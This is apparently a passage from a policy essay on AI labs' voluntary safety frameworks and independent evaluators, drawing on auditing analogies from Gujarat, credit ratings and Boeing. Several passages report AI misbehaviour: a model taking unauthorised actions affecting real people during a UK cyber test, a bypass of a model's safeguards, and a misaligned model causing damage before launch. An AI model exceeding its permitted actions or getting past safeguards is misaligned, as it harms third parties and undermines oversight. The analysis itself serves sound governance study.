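On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, and waiting for proof would have meant acting after the speed-up had happened.

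Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to keep records of all critical AI development and search them for threats, finish ambitious security projects, test its models and filters more thoroughly, and publish reports with outside review, but it doesn't have to pause. The declaration therefore fits the argument that companies are more candid about crossing thresholds when the resulting obligations are lighter. But METR had published its findings five days before the declaration, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. Either the findings or the legal risk could also explain the declaration's timing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

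Outsiders still can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic has a stronger reason to withhold evidence when it is more commercially valuable.

Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on general releases twenty days after the declaration, though the company no longer had a promise to pause. A company can therefore restrain itself without a binding promise, at least when its leaders consider the losses bearable. The old promise was supposed to make the company pause even when its leaders considered the losses too great.

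### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two main thresholds. A model with High ability in an area such as hacking or biology needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical ability also needs them during development.

It also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that relaxing won't add meaningfully to the chance of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but a company can remain more protective than a reckless rival and still fall far below its original standard.

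The Critical threshold did affect an expensive decision in August 2026, when it led OpenAI to slow work on Astra. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that month that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

A company learns most about its rules when it first has to apply them, which is a reason to revise them then. But by then it also knows which model the rules are delaying and what the delay costs. One solution is to judge the current model by the old rules and apply the new ones only to later models.

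Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels" that work much like the other companies' thresholds. In the February 2025 version, Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others did. Anthropic moved to a similar position a year later. Google's September 2025 revision extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments, which many product rules don't cover.

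All three companies have therefore made some of their most demanding safeguards depend on what competitors do. Each arrangement is understandable by itself, but together they mean that one careless developer could give all the others a reason to relax their own safeguards.

### How well do companies keep their promises?

The broadest attempt to measure whether AI companies keep such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They scored 16 companies on eight promises that leading developers made to the Biden administration starting in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

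The scores rely on what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have had good security that it didn't describe. Companies have sensible reasons to keep details of their defences private. Even so, strong security is one of the more expensive promises on the list, and the one with the least public evidence that companies had kept their word.

Breaking a promise has also tended to have few consequences. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the model stayed on the market.

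### Public goals and graded progress

Anthropic has replaced some of its old promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic reports on whether it has met them and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it isn't meeting them.

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal system at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme at getting past the company's filters on chemical and biological weapons. The programme pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The target was specific and measurable, and Anthropic deserves credit for meeting it early. An earlier goal, to "launch" ambitious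 security projects, was much easier to meet, because a project can be launched without achieving anything.

Public goals avoid much of the time-inconsistency problem because missing one doesn't delay a release, but for the same reason they don't replace the old promise. Anthropic also chooses the goals and grades itself on them. Williams and Freund suggest adding binding promises that would be relatively easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for each goal or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

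### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained. It will also wait if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match them.

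This leaves out a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The condition about all competitors is also hard to meet. If each of five rivals independently had a 90% chance of proving that it was careful, the chance that all five did would be only 59%.

The two promises may not apply yet, despite the November declaration. In a report dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not itself met the threshold.

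Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has changed its default. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two policies might give similar results. But companies hide much of what they do, and when Anthropic doesn't know how careful a rival is, the new default makes it more likely than the old one to carry on with weaker safeguards.

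A joint promise would help, because no company would have to commit first. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". Any signatory could still gain by being the first to cut corners.

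### Giving a published promise legal force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. If they change the framework substantially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m in penalties for each violation.

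The law makes breaking a promise only slightly more expensive for the largest companies. OpenAI was earning $50bn a year in November, and at that rate the $1m penalty is about ten minutes' revenue. In the invented example at the start of this section, keeping the promise cost $1bn and breaking it cost $400m. The penalty would have raised the cost of breaking it to $401m. A penalty set as a share of the model's revenue would grow as the temptation to break the promise grew.

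Companies can also choose what to promise. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so its more ambitious plans can stay in a voluntary policy. If lawmakers punish companies for falling short of ambitious promises, companies will write vague or modest ones. Legal minimum requirements would reduce this problem, since a company couldn't escape them by promising less.

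Vague wording has already caused a dispute. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for hacking ability. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A legal duty to follow a framework is hard to enforce when the company that wrote it is also best placed to say what it meant.

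The law also lets a company rewrite a promise just before it becomes expensive to keep, as long as the company explains why. A notice period would help. If changes that weakened a framework took effect only after six months, a company couldn't use them to allow a release planned for next week. Changes that strengthened the framework could apply at once. An emergency exception would probably be necessary, because a framework can contain mistakes, but someone outside the company should decide when to grant it.

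## Can independent gatekeepers resist the same pressure?

An outside reviewer can also be tempted to be lenient. A reviewer paid by the company it checks may lose that client if its verdict is harsh, and the biggest clients are the most expensive to lose.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement for two years on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

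- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants, usually within a few weeks, and took the same readings again. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

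Some auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A hypothetical example shows why the changes probably depend on each other. Suppose an auditor expects $10m of future business from a large client, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending it. Honesty costs the auditor $5m on average. If a regulator rechecks one report in ten and fines the auditor $10m for a false one, the expected fine for lying is $1m, so the auditor lies. For a client worth $1m, honesty costs $0.5m on average, so the auditor tells the truth. Random assignment removes the cost of honesty for both clients,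 so the same fine is enough to deter lying.

### Kinder ratings for bigger clients

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its grades rose to match, but only on bonds that promised higher fees or were of poorer quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer.

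Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied bonds backed by mortgages and other loans. After allowing for credit risk, they found that rating agencies gave better grades to issuers that brought them more business. The effect was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom before 2008.

The same reviewers graded larger and smaller clients on one scale, which allows a comparison that is missing for most AI companies. The comparison supports the shortfall claim and suggests that leniency does the most harm where quality is hard to measure. A second engineer can repeat a dust reading, but competent analysts can disagree about a complicated mortgage bond, and evaluators can certainly disagree about a frontier model.

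### Boeing's own inspectors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor had led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. By late 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The employees who did this work represented the government, but Boeing paid them. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

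Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed to this reclassification, according to the House committee that investigated the crashes. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know.

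The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20bn, so the company would have gained from stricter inspectors. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individually each manufacturer's employee who does certification work on its behalf, and allowed fines for managers who interfere with them, but it didn't end delegation. The FAA's acting head had told senators that doing all the certification work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8bn.

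### What independence requires

The factories and the bond issuers could replace a reviewer they disliked, so someone other than the developer has to choose the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper's income can't depend on the verdict. The FAA had legal power over the 737 MAX but lacked information, so a gatekeeper also needs access to whatever the developer's staff know. It needs enough time to use that access, which JPMorgan's model reviewers didn't get.

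A gatekeeper also needs a way to give a bad result consequences, or it can only advise the developer. It might have the right to publish the result, or the power to stop a deployment, either directly or through a regulator. Gujarat's auditors couldn't close a factory, but they reported to a regulator that could.

The table applies these conditions to five bodies. METR is a nonprofit, while the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government testers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the company's directors.

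| Gatekeeper | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Access and time | Can it stop a release? | Can it publish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | The developer | Donors | Deep and continuing at Anthropic since October 2026, often brief before that | No | Yes, though developers may redact |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government, but developers decide what access to give | UK taxpayers | Includes models with safeguards switched off | No | Yes |
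| CAISI | The US government, with access mostly by agreement | US taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | Not by itself | Yes, but it sits within a department that promotes American AI |
| OpenAI's committee | OpenAI | OpenAI | Internal | Yes | Not its main role |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees choose their successors | Anthropic | Through the company | Only through the directors it appoints | It can request an outside review |

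The outside bodies can test and publish but can't stop a release, while OpenAI's committee can stop one but belongs to the company.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR is funded by donations and was not paid for its recent tests of Anthropic's models. METR (2025) wrote in a progress report that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5m in the following year. At its November 2026 revenue rate, OpenAI would take in the combined $15m in under three hours.

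Testers who don't charge developers avoid the rating agencies' problem of being paid by the companies they rate, but they still depend on developers' goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now got days with a model instead of weeks. Several often had to share one connection with a usage limit, which ruled out large tests.

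The tests before Anthropic's 2026 releases were small. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text. METR (2026) produced its Mythos 5.2 summary under the same terms, based on observations from September.

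In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found parts of the argument weak. METR's confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer can't have it before a launch.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked dangerous hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called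 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they couldn't check that evidence against the company's records. Anthropic didn't use its right to veto the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers would never have seen a vetoed review.

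The agreement about low risk is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reason weakens with each stronger model, and the stronger models are the valuable ones.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Amodei promised them permanent access and the right to publish without the company's editorial control, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". The team's six members have company computers and a place to work, according to Akinai (2026) in Japan's Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

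METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what deeper access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic claimed a speed-up below a factor of two in its August report, but added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders learned how close the estimate was to two because METR had read both versions and could publish its own view. Anthropic could still redact confidential details, but METR could disclose that details had been redacted and say whether they mattered to the findings.

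In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties and said that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR can't act like a bank regulator. But the October review criticised Anthropic harshly, even under worse terms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR only flatters Anthropic. A better test will come when METR wants to publish something that could delay a valuable release. If Anthropic ended METR's access then, it would publicly break its word, but no law prevents it from doing so.

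Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, yet it has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell Claude to companies. Accenture is large enough to survive without that business, but its size may not protect its independence, since the rating agencies yielded to issuers even though they could have survived losing any one of them.

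Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but that precedent is less reassuring than he may intend. JPMorgan had about 65 federal examiners on site during the London Whale trades. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its bank supervisors were too deferential. One person told the review that they had seen capture, in which regulators come to see things as the industry does, set in within three weeks of starting the job. Moving evaluators between labs every year or so would reduce this, but each move would waste some of the knowledge they had worked to gain.

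In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra suggests another safeguard, in which evaluators investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from those friendly to the developer. This would do part of the job that back-checks did in Gujarat, but evaluators can publish only what the developer allows, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed.

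### Government testers

Governments can fund testers without money from the labs. The UK institute has also published results that embarrassed a developer and itself. In one test, it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported this in August and no longer gives models internet access by default.

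A gatekeeper's tests can cause harm, which is a reason to regulate testers as well. The institute can't stop a release. Its government wants AI investment and has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of models before release. The review excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The exclusion spares small developers and academics a review that few of them could manage. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so review before release matters most for these models.

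Events that month showed how far an ordinary model's release can be reversed. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Amazon then reportedly found a way to bypass those safeguards and have the model search for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the government banned non-US citizens from using either model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from others, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic built a system to detect such attacks.

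The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, giving the model to a small group of partners first on 26 June, but objected to this becoming "the long-term default".

Both cases count against the claim that valuable models escape review. Officials took one of the industry's most valuable products off the market within three days of its launch. But Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow and gave attackers no more help than they could get from other public models, and there was no published standard to settle the matter. Both companies asked for a predictable process. A developer deciding whether to take part in a voluntary review must now also consider how the government could respond to a refusal.

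### Can a buyer and promoter of AI judge it?

The same government buys AI for its armed forces, promotes American business through its Commerce Department, and was fighting Anthropic in court that summer. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the Fable restrictions, he said officials had worked to "analyze and approve" the model and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

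These interests can make a government stricter or more lenient. A government is a likely victim of hacking, so it has good reason to be strict about hacking tools. The Pentagon was similarly patient with security checks on its chatbots. A government that wants its companies to win the AI race has less reason to delay a model that gives bad medical advice or makes workers easier to replace. A government that is angry with a company may be strict for the wrong reason, as a judge found about the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

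The United States has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, but the FAA still relied heavily on Boeing. Presidents can also put pressure on a separate agency. In 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and ordered the commission to decide on reactor licences within 18 months.

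A separate AI regulator would still be better placed than CAISI to resist pressure. Its leaders could serve fixed terms, and a levy could protect its budget. Several bodies that answer to different people would be safer than one. For example, the UK institute has no stake in whether the Pentagon likes a supplier, and METR does not buy weapons.

### Boards and trusts

A company's own board has excellent access and can act quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with them. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86bn. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't openly about a model's safety, but the directors had full legal authority and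 still couldn't withstand pressure from people who stood to lose a lot of money.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower job. Altman sat on it at first but left in September 2024. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, their terms included the committee's authority to halt a release, which makes that power harder to remove quietly. Delaying one model is probably also easier than dismissing a popular chief executive.

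Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, which protects them from the temptation OpenAI's staff faced. But Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. As of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trustees had not used their right to request an outside review of the August report, although METR reviewed parts of it anyway.

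### Assigning evaluators

The Gujarat scheme could be adapted to AI fairly directly. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, an agency would assign an evaluator to each model, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's revenue alone would raise about $50m a year.

In 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign a credit rating agency to rate each new structured bond. The final law replaced the requirement with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Stigler would have expected this outcome because the agencies and the banks had far more at stake than any single investor.

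In AI, expertise is a harder problem than money. Random assignment achieves little if only three organisations can test a model for dangerous biology, and it might select the one that knows least about it. The labs also pay more than any nonprofit and can hire away the best evaluators. An agency could start by drawing from a short list of qualified teams for each kind of danger and use the fund to train more. Back-checks would have to concentrate on tests with a clear result, such as whether a model broke into a particular system, because they couldn't settle whether its good behaviour was genuine.

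Independent evaluators can also arrive too late. After the Hugging Face break-in, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests, before any launch. An evaluator assigned two weeks before release would be too late to prevent that damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, suggests that developers will let outsiders look earlier. All four companies volunteered, though, and a regulator most needs access to the developers that refuse it.

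### Power to block a model

Amodei's November proposals for a federal law include testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and government power to stop risky training. Anthropic had been more cautious in private. According to a critic's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft bill the company shared with Congress set a very high bar for the government to block a model and would have overridden much state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

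Lyons objects to drug-style approval because nobody can test a model against everything users might ask, and that objection applies here too. Officials who can block a model may do so too often, because they get blamed for disasters but rarely for delayed benefits. Large developers could use a slow approval process to keep out smaller ones. A president could also use the process to punish a company, a serious worry after the events of 2026.

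A narrower power would meet some of these objections. Suppose a regulator could stop a release or an internal deployment for 30 days, on written grounds based on test results, and needed a court's permission to extend the stop. If it reviewed 20 models a year and stopped one in 20 by mistake, the industry would face about one unnecessary month-long delay a year. The developer could challenge a political decision in court, and the written grounds would gradually form the published standard that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked in June.

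A thirty-day stop won't help if nobody can say what evidence the regulator should require before lifting it. Testers can already answer that reasonably well for hacking, as Anthropic did when it fixed Fable's safeguards. They can't yet do so for misalignment, so a court asked to extend the stop would have little to rely on except experts who disagree.
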